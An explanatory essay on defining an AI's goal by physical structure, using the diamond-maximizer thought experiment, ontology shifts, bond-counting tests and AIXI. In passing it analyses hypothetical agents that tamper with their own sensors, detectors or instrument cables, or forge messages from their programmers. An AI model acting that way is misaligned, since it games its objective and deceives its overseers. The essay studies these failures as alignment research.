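# Defining an AI's Goal by Physical Structure: Diamonds, Carbon Bonds and Changes of World-Model

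## How a change of world-model can leave a goal undefined

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions for their expected results. Theorists usually represent its goal as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. The agent can apply this rule only to outcomes as its internal model of the world represents them, and a learning system will sometimes replace that model with a better one. A goal that engineers wrote in terms of the old model may then refer to nothing in the new one, or to something they did not intend. One proposed remedy is to define the goal by a regular physical structure that any accurate observer should recognise. The standard example is diamond, which a chemist can describe as carbon atoms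 each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose engineers build what the literature calls a diamond maximizer, an agent whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The data it receives from its camera and other instruments are its *percepts*. A percept is distinct from whatever caused it. The camera produces a grid of numbers, for example, and a good photograph of a diamond can produce much the same grid as the stone itself. To plan, the agent needs a *world-model*, an internal description of its environment that it uses to predict the effects of its actions. Much of the model describes things the agent never observes. For instance, the agent infers the arrangement of carbon atoms inside a stone because that arrangement explains the stone's hardness and the way it bends light. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity that explains observations a *latent variable*.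 A world-model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and states it contains, such as atoms and bonds in one model or fields in another.

The amount of diamond in the world is a latent variable too, so the utility function has to be defined on the agent's world-model rather than on its camera input. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) illustrates this with an imagined agent whose utility function is the number of paperclips in the world. The agent's world-model must include paperclips, but researchers know very little about what it would take for a model to represent them at all, let alone to keep representing them as the model changes.

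A deliberately crude world-model shows where a goal's attachment to the model can fail. The model represents each atom as a token with a number for its element, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens. The goal is well defined as long as the agent keeps this model. For each plan, the agent predicts the resulting arrangement of atoms and counts the tokens that qualify, then picks the plan with the highest expected count.

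### New physics and new bookkeeping

An *ontology shift* is a change in the world-model that replaces, splits or removes the things the agent built the model from. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, includes "ontological crises", in which the agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, uses a different ontology from the real world's. Peter de Blanc had analyzed such crises formally in a 2011 paper. For the diamond maximizer, the shift can arise in two ways.

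A discovery in physics can leave the goal undefined. Suppose the engineers know about atoms but not nuclei, so the agent's world-model treats carbon atoms as basic objects, tokens of type 6. The agent then runs experiments whose results make sense only if atoms have parts, and it adopts a better model built from protons, neutrons and electrons. A chemist would easily identify carbon atoms in the new model as nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still recognize diamonds. But the utility function includes no instruction for making that translation. It still refers to tokens of type 6, and the new model contains none, whatever the agent does.

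If every possible future scores zero, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, which sounds harmless. An agent that spreads its belief over several hypotheses may do something stranger. Write Q for all the outcomes in which matter consists of nuclei and quantum fields, and let the utility function return the same constant, c, for each of them. The expected utility of an action a is then

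EU(a) = P(Q) · c + Σ P(w | a) · U(w),

where the sum runs over the outcomes w that lie outside Q. No action alters the laws of physics, so the first term is equal for all actions and drops out of the comparison. Only the second term can decide the agent's choice, even if the evidence has pushed the total probability of those outcomes down to one in a billion. And the outcomes outside Q are peculiar. They are worlds where atoms really are indivisible and something else explains the experiments, for example a gigantic computer, itself built of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would work to increase the diamond in *those* worlds. It would behave exactly like an agent that assigned the quantum worlds no probability at all, and it is hard to guess what that would mean for the world it is actually in.

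Engineers today could avoid this particular failure by writing the goal in terms of quantum physics. But physicists have worked with quantum fields for only about a century, and something more fundamental may underlie them. A design that is safe only if current physics is final makes a large assumption, which its designers should at least state.

People run into a similar problem. Someone might learn that reality consists of atoms and the void, and conclude that it has no room for love or persons. Their attachments formed around a mental picture with people in it, and they cannot find those people in the new picture, which has only atoms. Most recover, but nobody has written down the procedure they use.

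An agent's world-model can also change without any discovery about matter, because as the agent learns, it will find more compact ways to encode what it already knows. A one-carat diamond holds about 10²² carbon atoms, and no realistic machine will store a token for each. It will keep something closer to a set of models at different scales, with wings and airflow for aeronautics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. It might then replace the individual atoms of a crystal with a single entry that gives the lattice type, volume and purity. Its predictions about the crystal could all stay the same, but a utility function that counts tokens of type 6 (carbon atoms) would now return zero for any diamond encoded this way.

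This second kind of shift should happen much earlier than the first. An agent must outdo human physics to change what it takes diamonds to consist of, but it needs only a more efficient encoding to change how it represents them, and limited memory and time push it to find one from the start. Engineers building a diamond maximizer would therefore probably meet the problem long before their machine discovered any new physics. This argument is plausible but untested, though its main premise is hard to dispute. It is less certain that a new encoding would break the goal. The agent might keep an atomic description in reserve and unpack the summary whenever it has to evaluate an outcome, in which case the old utility function would still work but require more computation. To do this, the agent would need a dependable rule for moving between levels of description, and *Embedded Agency* also lists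 "multi-level modeling", the use of several models of one world at different levels, as an open problem.

### Why diamond, and what the thought experiment leaves out

Theorists chose diamond as an example because they could define it, not because it has special importance for AI. The article *Diamond maximizer* in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. It defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (that is, bonded by sharing electrons) to exactly four others. If an agent with a goal such as human flourishing went wrong after an ontology shift, one could always blame the vagueness of the goal, since people disagree about what flourishing is. There is little disagreement about what diamond is, so if a diamond maximizer still fails, the cause must be something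 else. The article concludes that the complexity of human values is only part of what makes alignment hard.

A precise definition should also prevent two familiar failures: an optimizer can settle on an extreme case that fits the wording of the goal but not its intent, or find that something its designers never considered scores highest. Arbital therefore leaves the finer details of "bonded" to the reader, provided that the definition does not give its highest score to things nobody would call diamond.

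The definition is exact only within an ontology that includes protons, neutrons and shared electrons. The engineers who knew only atoms could not have written it, and an agent whose model lacked protons could not apply it. Although the definition settles what we mean by diamond, it does not specify how to identify diamond in the agent's own model.

If nobody can specify an agent that reliably makes diamonds, then probably nobody can specify one that reliably promotes anything as complicated as human welfare. But success with diamonds would still leave the harder task of saying what human welfare is. A reader who commented on the Arbital entry doubted that the diamond problem is much easier than the one people really care about, but agreed that it is a good example.

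The thought experiment sharpens the problem by assuming several things away, most obviously any practical limit on computing power. The task is to state a program, however inefficient, that would create about as much diamond as an agent physically could if it ran on an unrealistically large but finite computer. If theorists cannot state the program even on those terms, slow hardware is not the obstacle.

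Arbital describes the problem in two versions, which differ in whether the agent must reason about itself. In the full version the agent's computer, however large, is a physical object in the universe that the agent is trying to fill with diamond. The agent must therefore recognise that damage to its hardware would end its work, keep its goal intact when it modifies itself or builds other agents, and deal with other agents that can predict what it will do. The "unreflective" version removes these requirements by placing the agent on a Cartesian computer, which stands outside the physical world and exchanges only fixed signals with it, much as Descartes separated mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei, like the unreflective diamond maximizer, is outside the world he acts on. He plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons,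 can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself as part of it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff.

In that version, the agent has unlimited computing power, a clear goal and no need to think about itself, but it still does not know in advance what laws its universe obeys. According to Arbital, the main remaining difficulty is plausibly connecting the utility function to a world-model whose form the designers cannot foresee. This isolates the problem, but an agent with unlimited computing power does not need to compress its model, and compression causes the kind of shift that engineers should expect first. The simplified case is therefore better suited to studying a discovery in physics than the everyday reorganisation of a limited machine's knowledge.

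### The proposal

In 2023, a critic concisely stated the idea of tying a goal to physical structure. *The Control Problem* (Remmelt, 2023), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 2 June, argued that no method can keep self-sufficient, self-modifying AI safe over the long term. Remmelt credited the technical argument to his mentor, Forrest Landry. In the comments, another participant argued the opposite, relying on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that many kinds of mind modelling the same world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. The participant wrote that "we are mostly doomed" if the hypothesis is false, but that if it is true, designers can describe a goal in a way that survives changes of world-model, hand it to the AI and let the AI do whatever the goal requires.

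The best-known formula for the proposal comes from Remmelt, who conceded it for the sake of argument and gave no method for carrying it out. He wrote that one might define goals by "context-invariant perception of regular aspects of the environment", and gave the example of defining diamonds by "perception of tetrahedral carbon bonds". In every diamond, the four bonds of a carbon atom point to the corners of a tetrahedron. "Context-invariant" means that the agent must recognise this pattern in any circumstances and, for the purpose here, under any accurate world-model. Remmelt did not claim that anyone could build such a thing. He argued that even a sound way of doing it would be insufficient for long-term safety, because the machinery would go on changing its own code and parts through effects that it could not fully predict.

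A designer who wanted to supply the method would have several problems to solve. They would first need a *structural definition*, which states what the thing is by how its parts are arranged, and they would have to decide whether it describes the agent's percepts or the matter that causes them. The next step is *binding*, which means finding the part of the agent's world-model that represents the structure and connecting the utility function to it. When the model changes, they need *rebinding*, a rule that makes the connection again in the new ontology. Such a rule can work only if the new model can express the old concept, so the designer must choose concepts that other accurate models will also contain, and check whether the systems engineers train contain them. They must also get a trained agent to pursue the structure itself rather than something that merely accompanied it in training.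 Only after all this could they ask whether an agent with a stable goal would be safe.

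## Defining diamond by what is seen or by how carbon is bonded

Remmelt's phrase "perception of tetrahedral carbon bonds" leaves open what the agent would be trying to bring about. Suppose the diamond maximizer has a camera and a detector, a program that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the camera's images show a diamond. Engineers could give this agent at least three different goals. With a *sensor goal*, the agent tries to receive certain data, such as the pixel values that a good view of a diamond produces. With a *detector goal*, it tries to keep the detector's output close to 1. With a *structure goal*, it tries to bring about the arrangement of carbon atoms that the engineers designed the detector to find, whether or not the camera is pointing at it.

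When a diamond is moved from a table into a dark drawer, the camera records only black, so an agent with a sensor goal or a detector goal gives the stone no value. An agent with a structure goal values it exactly as much as before.

### Goals that stay well defined but miss the diamonds

One advantage of sensor goals is that they survive an ontology shift. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that an agent can avoid the problem entirely if its utility function refers only to percepts, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the rest of the ontology changes. A camera with a million pixels delivers a million numbers both before and after the agent discovers atomic nuclei. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which always tries to maximize the values that arrive through a reward channel.

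In the simple models that de Blanc studied, the agent receives symbols from a fixed alphabet and explains them by hidden states that it never observes. If it replaces a model that has four hidden states with one that has five, a utility function over sequences of symbols needs no translation. This depends on the sensors staying the same, which de Blanc assumed, and he listed sensor replacement among the questions for later work. An agent that replaced its camera with an electron microscope would have to reinterpret even a goal defined by sensor readings.

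A detector goal is as stable as a sensor goal, for the same reason. A sensor goal has the form U = f(o), where o is the sequence of percepts the agent receives and f is any rule for scoring them. A detector goal has the form U = D(o), where D is the detector. Since D is also a rule for scoring percepts, a detector goal is a sensor goal with a more elaborate rule. Under either goal, two worlds that produce the same percepts have the same utility.

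The agent can exploit this by fixing a printed photograph of a diamond in front of the lens, which takes much less effort than growing the stone and can produce the same camera data. It could also build a machine to guard the camera and show it such pictures for as long as possible. The agent may do this even if its world-model is perfectly accurate and represents the photograph as a photograph, because its utility function depends only on the images.

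With better instruments, the goal would still depend on what the instruments report. The engineers might add a balance, a hardness tester and an X-ray diffractometer, which reveals how a crystal's atoms are arranged by the way they scatter X-rays. A human forger would struggle to fool all of these at once, but the agent could feed false signals into the cables that carry their readings. If engineers trained the detector program on photographs, there is also no particular reason why the image that gets its highest possible output should show a diamond. And if the goal refers to whatever number the detector's hardware reports, the agent could alter the hardware.

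De Blanc objects that builders care about the changes an agent makes to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He would rather put the information about what they want into the utility function itself than into an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. A detector goal might still work well for years in a mine's sorting machine that cannot reach its own camera. But the risk of manipulation grows with the agent's abilities, and the diamond maximizer is assumed to be very capable.

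The proposal therefore needs a structure goal. Remmelt's wording already points that way, because no ordinary camera can record a carbon bond. The bonds in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres long, and the shortest visible wavelengths are more than two thousand times that. To "perceive" the bonds, an agent has to infer them from other data. The camera and detector would still be useful as sources of evidence about how much diamond there is, and the agent would have a reason to keep them honest: by hanging a photograph in front of the lens, it would only make itself worse informed. (One can also define diamonds as whatever causes the pictures, but that is a way of locating the structure in a world-model and does not say what the structure is.)

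The drawback of defining diamond by how carbon is bonded is that the goal has to be translated when the AI's world-model changes, whereas a goal about pictures still applies without translation.

### Counting bonds

The structure goal can use the definition in Arbital, which counts carbon atoms (nuclei with six protons) that bond to exactly four others. Arbital also brings in time. The utility of an entire history of the universe is the total "Minkowskian interval" that carbon atoms spend in this condition. For a single atom, this interval is the time that a clock travelling with it would show. In symbols,

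U(h) = Σᵢ ∫ [nᵢ(τ) = 4] dτ,

where h is the history, the sum runs over all carbon atoms i, nᵢ(τ) is the number of other carbon atoms to which atom i bonds at time τ on its own clock, and the square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 when it does not.

The choice of clock matters because, in relativity, observers moving relative to one another disagree about how long a process takes, but they all agree on what the travelling clock shows. Any accurate observer would therefore calculate the same utility, as the proposal requires. Because utility is summed over time, the agent gains by making diamonds early and making them last. A million atoms that qualify for a thousand years contribute as much as a billion that qualify for one year.

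According to Arbital, any such definition must not create an *unforeseen maximum*, an outcome that scores highest although nobody would recognise it as diamond. One way to check this is to apply the count to real substances. The arithmetic is easy for hydrocarbons with only single bonds, because each carbon atom forms four bonds and qualifies only if none of them is with a hydrogen atom.

| Substance | How its carbon atoms bond | Atoms that qualify |
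|---|---|---|
| Graphite | each to three other carbons | 0 |
| Neopentane, C₅H₁₂ | one with no hydrogen, four with three each | 1 of 5 |
| Adamantane, C₁₀H₁₆ | four with one hydrogen, six with two | 0 of 10 |
| Triamantane, C₁₈H₂₄ | one with no hydrogen, ten with one, seven with two | 1 of 18 |
| Bulk diamond | each to four other carbons, except at surfaces and flaws | nearly all |
| Lonsdaleite | each to four other carbons, in a hexagonal crystal | nearly all |
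| Amorphous four-bonded carbon | mostly to four other carbons, with no crystal | most |
| Silicon | contains no carbon | 0 |

Some of these scores are odd. Adamantane is the smallest molecule with the cage shape of the diamond lattice. Its ten carbon atoms sit almost exactly where they would in a diamond, yet it scores zero because each of them is also bonded to hydrogen. Triamantane, which consists of three such cages fused together, has only one qualifying atom. Neopentane has no cage and is a gas at room temperature, but one in five of its carbon atoms qualifies. Polyisobutylene, which makes up most of the rubber in inner tubes, scores higher still, because one in four of its carbon atoms is bonded to four others.

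None of these is an unforeseen maximum, because with a fixed supply of carbon the agent can score about four times as much from diamond as from polyisobutylene and about five times as much as from neopentane. It might still make them for a while, since utility accumulates over time. If it could produce polyisobutylene this week and diamond only next year, it would do well to make the polyisobutylene first and convert it later, provided that this did not delay the diamond. Its owners might find this alarming, although the agent would still end up making the diamond they wanted.

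Lonsdaleite and amorphous carbon are more serious problems because the agent might have no reason to convert them to diamond. In lonsdaleite, which occurs in some meteorites, each atom has four carbon neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron, as in diamond, so it gets full marks even though its layers stack differently. Amorphous four-bonded carbon has no repeating lattice. Manufacturers deposit it as a thin, hard coating, and in the best films well over four-fifths of the atoms have four carbon neighbours. An ideal film with no three-bonded atoms would score as high as diamond. If the agent could make one of these materials faster than diamond, the bond count would favour it, and converting the material to diamond afterwards would not raise the agent's score.

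It is debatable whether lonsdaleite is a counterexample to Arbital's condition, since mineralogists also call it hexagonal diamond. A disordered carbon film is harder to count as diamond. The four-neighbour count seems to pick out diamond only because graphite, the familiar alternative, fails it completely.

Silicon crystals have the same tetrahedral geometry as diamond, but their atoms have fourteen protons. A definition that mentioned only the angles and number of bonds would wrongly include silicon, so it must also require that each atom have six protons.

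### Looking one neighbour further

A carbon atom in diamond and one in an amorphous film can both have four neighbours at the same angles. The two differ in the positions of their neighbours' own neighbours. Materials scientists also need to draw this distinction when they simulate crystals atom by atom and want to know which atoms still belong to the lattice.

*Global transition path search for dislocation formation in Ge on Si(001)* (Maras, Trushin and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for identifying atoms in a diamond structure. The researchers used a simulation of 80,000 atoms to model a thin film of germanium on silicon, two elements that crystallise in this structure. Germanium's natural lattice spacing is 4 percent larger than silicon's, and the resulting strain can produce *dislocations*, lines along which the lattice is misaligned. To see these lines, the researchers had their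 software identify and hide every atom in perfect diamond surroundings.

They started from an older method called common neighbour analysis. For each pair of neighbouring atoms, it records three numbers: how many neighbours the pair shares, how many bonds join those shared neighbours to one another, and how many of those bonds form the longest continuous chain. The method works well for metals whose atoms pack like stacked oranges, each touching twelve others. Such atoms can stack in two regular ways. In the face-centred cubic arrangement, all twelve of an atom's pairs have the signature 421: four shared neighbours, two bonds among them, and a longest chain of one bond. In the hexagonal close-packed arrangement, six pairs have that signature and the other six have 422, because their two bonds connect to form a chain.

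The method fails when applied directly to diamond because two bonded atoms have no neighbours in common. A wider search radius would include the second neighbours, but the third neighbours are not much further away. The first three neighbour distances are about 0.154, 0.252 and 0.296 nanometres. Maras and colleagues note that a little strain or heat is enough to mix up the second and third neighbours.

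They avoided the difficulty by using a fact about the lattice. The cubic diamond structure consists of two interleaved face-centred cubic lattices, and an atom's second neighbours all lie on the same one as the atom itself. Their algorithm therefore runs as follows:

1. Find the atom's four nearest neighbours.
2. For each of the four, find its own nearest neighbours, leaving out the original atom. In a diamond lattice this gives three apiece, or twelve second neighbours.
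3. Set aside the four nearest neighbours. Calculate the average distance r̂ from the original atom to the twelve, and treat any two of the remaining thirteen atoms as neighbours if they are closer than r̂(1 + √2)/2.
4. Work out the three-number signature for each of the twelve pairs that include the original atom. If all twelve are 421, the atom is in cubic diamond. If they match the hexagonal close-packed pattern, it is in hexagonal diamond. Otherwise it is in neither.

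The formula in step 3 sets the limit halfway between the nearest and next-nearest distances in a face-centred cubic lattice, which are r̂ and √2 r̂. For diamond the limit is about 0.304 nanometres, slightly more than the distance to the third neighbours, but this does no harm because step 2 never lists them. The algorithm calculates r̂ afresh for each atom, so nobody has to choose a length in advance, and the test works equally well for compressed and expanded crystals. This is a considerable advantage when defining a goal, because engineers could get a fixed length wrong and the agent could exploit it.

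With this test, the definition can count a carbon atom when it bonds to four carbon atoms, its twelve second neighbours are also carbon, and those twelve have the cubic signature. Disordered carbon loses almost all of its score, because its second neighbours rarely fit the pattern. Neopentane and triamantane drop to zero. Each has one carbon atom bonded to four others, but none of those four is itself bonded to four carbons, so the central atom has fewer than twelve carbon second neighbours. The test labels lonsdaleite separately, so the engineers can decide whether to count it, whereas the bond count included it without their noticing.

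The engineers have to specify that the atoms must be carbon, because the algorithm checks only geometry. Maras and colleagues applied it to silicon and germanium. The documentation for mdapy, a separate software package that implements the same method, lists the positions of the atoms and the dimensions of the simulated box among its inputs, but no chemical elements. A perfect silicon crystal would pass the check, and so would cubic boron nitride, in which boron and nitrogen atoms alternate on the sites of a diamond lattice.

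The test also needs the coordinates of every atom, which a simulation stores but a diamond maximizer's world-model may not contain.

### Surfaces, missing atoms and heat

Every real diamond has a surface, and the atoms there lack some of their neighbours. *Identify diamond structure*, a manual page for the widely used visualisation program OVITO, describes how its version of the algorithm handles such cases with seven labels. One is for atoms with an unknown structure, three are for cubic diamond, and a matching three are for hexagonal diamond. The strictest cubic label is for an atom whose first and second neighbours all sit on lattice sites. The next is for an atom that bonds to a strictly classified atom and has its own four neighbours in place, but lacks at least one second neighbour. The loosest is for an atom that sits on a lattice site and is a second neighbour of a strictly classified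 atom, although one of its own immediate neighbours is missing or displaced.

If a single atom is missing from a crystal, the number of atoms counted as diamond depends on the definition. Four atoms lose an immediate neighbour, so the bond count excludes them. Another twelve lose a second neighbour. An agent that counted only atoms with the strictest label would therefore exclude sixteen, while one that accepted all three labels for cubic diamond would exclude none.

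The choice of label hardly matters for a gemstone. In a one-carat diamond cut into a cube, only about one atom in seven million would lie on the surface. In a cube five nanometres across, about a tenth of the atoms are on the surface, and the strictest label would exclude about a fifth of all the atoms. An agent using that label would mildly prefer large crystals to diamond dust. The engineers should know that they have built in this preference, even though most people would probably share it.

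Stacking faults, where the layers of a crystal follow one another in the wrong order, raise a similar question. When Maras and colleagues examined one, the algorithm classified its atoms as hexagonal diamond, which made the fault easy to find. A rule against lonsdaleite would therefore exclude a few layers of any ordinary diamond with such a fault, giving the agent some reason to repair or regrow the stone. Engineers could avoid this by accepting hexagonal atoms only in a thin layer inside a cubic crystal, but they would have to specify the maximum thickness.

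Heat makes atoms vibrate about their lattice sites. According to Maras and colleagues, their method is insensitive to small displacements, which was one reason they developed it, but large displacements can still affect its results. OVITO also offers a method that compares each atom's surroundings with stored templates, including ones for both kinds of diamond and for graphene, a single layer of graphite. OVITO's *Polyhedral template matching* describes this method as more reliable under strong thermal fluctuations and strain. The two tests can therefore disagree about atoms in the same hot crystal.

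A few misclassified atoms are a nuisance to a scientist making a picture of a simulation, but they can change how an optimizer acts. If hot atoms fail the test for a fraction of each second, an agent that sums utility over time can raise its score by refrigerating its diamonds, and it may spend resources on cooling that nobody wanted. Diamond is so stiff that the effect should be slight at room temperature, and the engineers could reduce it further by averaging each atom's position over many vibrations. Still, a test that works well for describing crystals may need further checks before it can serve as a goal.

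### Laboratory-grown stones

A definition by structure does not depend on where a stone came from. Manufacturers can now grow diamonds with the same lattice as mined ones, and regulators have had to decide whether these are diamonds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, used to define a diamond as "a natural mineral" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). In its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018), the commission removed "natural", reasoning that laboratory-made products with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined diamonds are diamonds too. The commissioners approved the revised guides by five votes to none (FTC, 2018).

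The remaining definition is structural. A diamond is a mineral "consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric system", with a hardness of 10, a specific gravity of about 3.52 and a refractive index of 2.42. In mineralogy, "isometric" means cubic, so the commission's wording classifies materials in much the same way as the second-neighbour test. It excludes silicon because of its composition, lonsdaleite because its crystal system is not cubic, and amorphous carbon because it has no crystal system.

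Yet the FTC still restricts how sellers may use the word, whatever a stone's structure. Under the same guides, it is deceptive to sell a stone as a "diamond", without qualification, if it has fewer than seventeen polished facets. A seller who calls a laboratory-grown stone "cultured" must also make clear that it was not mined. Yood, a trade lawyer interviewed by National Jeweler, thought the new definition less important than it seemed, and said that "diamond" on its own still meant a natural one. Others in the trade objected to the change, including Martin Rapaport, chairman of the Rapaport Group, who complained that the commission had looked only at physical properties and had ignored "scarcity and value differentiation". In 2015, the International Organization for Standardization had instead defined diamond as "created by nature".

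*ASA Upholds Complaints Over Unqualified Use of ‘Diamond’ in Lab-Grown Jewellery Advertising* (Singla, 2026) reports that the retailer Novita Diamonds defended its advertisements before Britain's Advertising Standards Authority. It argued that its stones met the scientific definition of diamond because they had the same chemical composition, crystal structure and physical properties as mined diamonds. The regulator acknowledged the similarities but ruled against the company because it considered a stone's origin to be material information for consumers. The US trade has not settled the matter either. *After CIBJO, "Synthetic" Battle Moves to FTC* (Bates, September 2026) reported that industry groups were trying to influence how the FTC's guides treat laboratory-grown stones.

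None of this affects the diamond maximizer, whose goal is diamond by stipulation. But an agent buying stones for a jeweller's customers could apply the structural definition correctly every time and still buy stones that many of them did not want.

The engineers could add a condition on origin, such as that the crystal formed underground without human help. But this is a fact about the stone's past, and two stones with identical arrangements of atoms could have different origins. Gem laboratories can usually tell lab-grown stones from mined ones because the different conditions in which they form leave different patterns of growth and impurities. Those patterns are evidence of a stone's origin, just as an image is evidence of a diamond. If the engineers wrote the patterns into the goal in place of the origin, a capable agent could learn to grow stones that had them.

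## Locating diamond inside the agent's world-model

Suppose the engineers have an exact test for diamond that settles every question about surfaces, heat and stacking faults. To use it as a goal, they still have to find the carbon atoms in the agent's world-model.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* introduces the difficulty with AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable way in which its actions might lead to its percepts. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs predicted percepts, including the reward signal. AIXI drops any program that has made a wrong prediction and gives the others weights that halve with each extra bit of length. Simplified to a single choice, it scores an action a by

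V(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, a),

where the sum runs over the programs q that have predicted everything correctly so far, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, a) is the reward that q predicts if the agent does a. No real computer could evaluate this sum. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, but it has the same trouble with diamonds.

To make AIXI maximize diamond, the engineers would replace R(q, a) with D(q, a), the number of qualifying carbon atoms in the world that q describes. They can read R directly because the reward is part of the program's output. They know the format of that output, since it has to match the signals AIXI receives, but they know nothing about the format of anything else in the program.

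Three programs could make identical predictions about AIXI's webcam in very different ways. One keeps a list of atoms with their coordinates. Another stores the crystal as a sum of waves, so that no single number stands for any atom. The third, Arbital's own example, simulates a large universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves and has a reason to predict what the webcam will show. To get D from this third program, a rule would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and read its members' thoughts, and even then it would work only if one of them had already worked out how much diamond there was around AIXI. The same rule would also have to work for the list, the waves and every other program that predicts well. Nobody knows of such a rule, so AIXI can maximize only functions of its percepts, and a photograph of diamond in front of the lens will serve as well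 as real diamond.

### Allowing only worlds made of atoms

The engineers could instead dictate the format. Arbital calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic, and gives it the crude world-model in which a carbon atom is a token of type 6 with a list of its neighbours. It works as follows:

1. Every hypothesis is a complete simulated universe of classical, indivisible atoms. The agent can therefore count the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others in any future it considers.
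2. The agent gives each universe a starting probability.
3. A fixed rule converts events in a simulated universe into percepts. It takes the simulated photons that strike the simulated webcam and translates them into data in the real webcam's format.
4. The agent raises the probability of universes whose translated data match what it actually receives.
5. For each action, it calculates the expected count up to some future date, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way. It then takes the action with the highest count.

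This design needs two additions to work. Classical physics wrongly implies that a hot oven should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so Arbital lets the engineers add makeshift rules until their simulations reproduce everything they have observed. Nothing in a universe of atoms marks which part is the agent, so Arbital also assumes that each simulated universe contains a single, impenetrable computer and that the agent knows it is running on it.

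AIXI-atomic might do well until it met evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. The true explanation is not among its hypotheses, so the agent assigns it probability zero, and no experiment can raise that probability. The agent must divide all its belief among universes of classical atoms, favouring the simplest one that fits the data.

Some invented numbers show which universe that is likely to be. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability. The agent could keep its old physics and add a special 50-bit rule for every anomalous experiment. Or it could suppose that the giant atomic computer from the earlier example is simulating quantum physics and feeding the agent's webcam. Describing the computer and the quantum laws might take 10,000 bits, however many anomalies there are. The two explanations are equally long after 200 anomalies. After 300, the computer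 explanation is 5,000 bits shorter, so the odds favour it by 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ to one. The computer would have to be enormous, but its size hardly counts against this explanation, because a huge machine with a regular design can have a short description.

The agent now predicts quantum experiments as well as any physicist. But in its world-model, a diamond on the laboratory table is a pattern in the giant computer's memory, and its utility function counts only carbon atoms in the universe outside that computer. Growing another diamond would change the memory without raising the count. The agent would give up every diamond on Earth for a slight chance of increasing the number of carbon bonds outside the computer. It might run demanding calculations in the hope that someone outside would build a bigger machine out of diamond.

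AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis in which matter is really made of nuclei, so even a rule for translating its goal from atoms to nuclei would not help.

### Ways of finding the diamonds

AIXI admits every computable hypothesis, which is too many for anyone to read, and AIXI-atomic admits too few to include the true one. Arbital proposes looking for a language for world-models that engineers can read and that still lets an agent describe whatever world it is in. One example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show how they influence one another over time. Arbital expects, without citing a proof, that such networks can represent any program with limited memory. An engineer can follow the arrows back from a camera image to its causes. A richer language might also have objects and a hierarchy of categories. With luck, the simplest accurate model would already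 contain a category for diamond, say number 803,844, and the engineers would only have to find it.

Unfortunately, any language that can describe every world can also describe a simulator. The most natural network might represent a computer running another program that models the world. The arrows would then show how the computer's memory changes, and the engineers would be no closer to finding carbon than they were with AIXI.

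If the model turns out to be readable, the engineers could search it for something that fits a description. In Arbital's version, they would look for things made of six smaller parts of one sort, near six of another and six of a third, that share parts of the first sort with four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The three sorts are electrons, protons and neutrons, although the description doesn't name them. Of Arbital's suggestions, this comes closest to defining diamond by its physical structure alone. A practical advantage is that the engineers can repeat the search whenever the agent changes its model.

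The engineers have to know the world-model's language well enough to guess what carbon would look like in it. If the agent has compressed a crystal into one entry for its lattice, volume and purity, the search will find no groups of six. The search can also be too strict. If it requires six neutrons, it will match carbon-12 but miss carbon-13, which has seven and makes up about 1.1 percent of natural carbon. If an atom and its four neighbours must all fit, about 5 percent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond will fail, and the agent may start purifying isotopes. A search for pattern alone can also be too loose, because a detailed simulation of a diamond on a chemist's computer has parts related to one another in the same way as the atoms in a real diamond. To exclude the simulation, the engineers would have to define "near" and "bonded" physically, which is harder to do without naming any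 physics.

Engineers could avoid describing diamond's structure by showing the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and defining diamond as whatever caused the pictures. They would need a world-model in which they could identify those causes, and a way to choose among them, because a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the lamp, the lens, the stone and the jeweller who put it there. They could vary the other causes until the stone was the only one that all the pictures shared.

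Arbital describes a stranger problem with defining a goal by the "most probable cause" of some pictures, which it calls "Christiano's hack". Suppose an advanced AI thinks it likely that a distant civilisation with vast computers exists, and can predict that this civilisation will simulate 999 AIs with exactly the same percepts as its own. If it considers itself equally likely to be any of the thousand AIs, it will conclude, with 99.9 percent probability, that its diamond pictures come from the civilisation's computer. Its goal then refers to whatever the simulators have arranged to be the cause. The simulators never have to contact the AI, since it only has to predict what they will do. This depends on the AI both believing in such a civilisation and giving each copy equal weight. There is no evidence that any AI would do both, but engineers who define a goal this way are relying on their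 AI not doing so.

Any of these methods may find several candidates for diamond. In that case, Arbital proposes that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant, instead of pursuing a weighted mixture of the candidates. To ask them, the agent must first find the programmers in its world-model. If the engineers define the programmers as the source of messages on a particular wire, the agent can forge the messages. If the engineers define the programmers as people, the agent might report that it was looking for programmers made of carbon atoms and could find only quantum fields. Arbital suggests the agent might be able to identify the programmers as the agents that caused its code to exist. The programmers could also inspect the model and point out the diamonds themselves, but they might have to do so again after every ontology shift.

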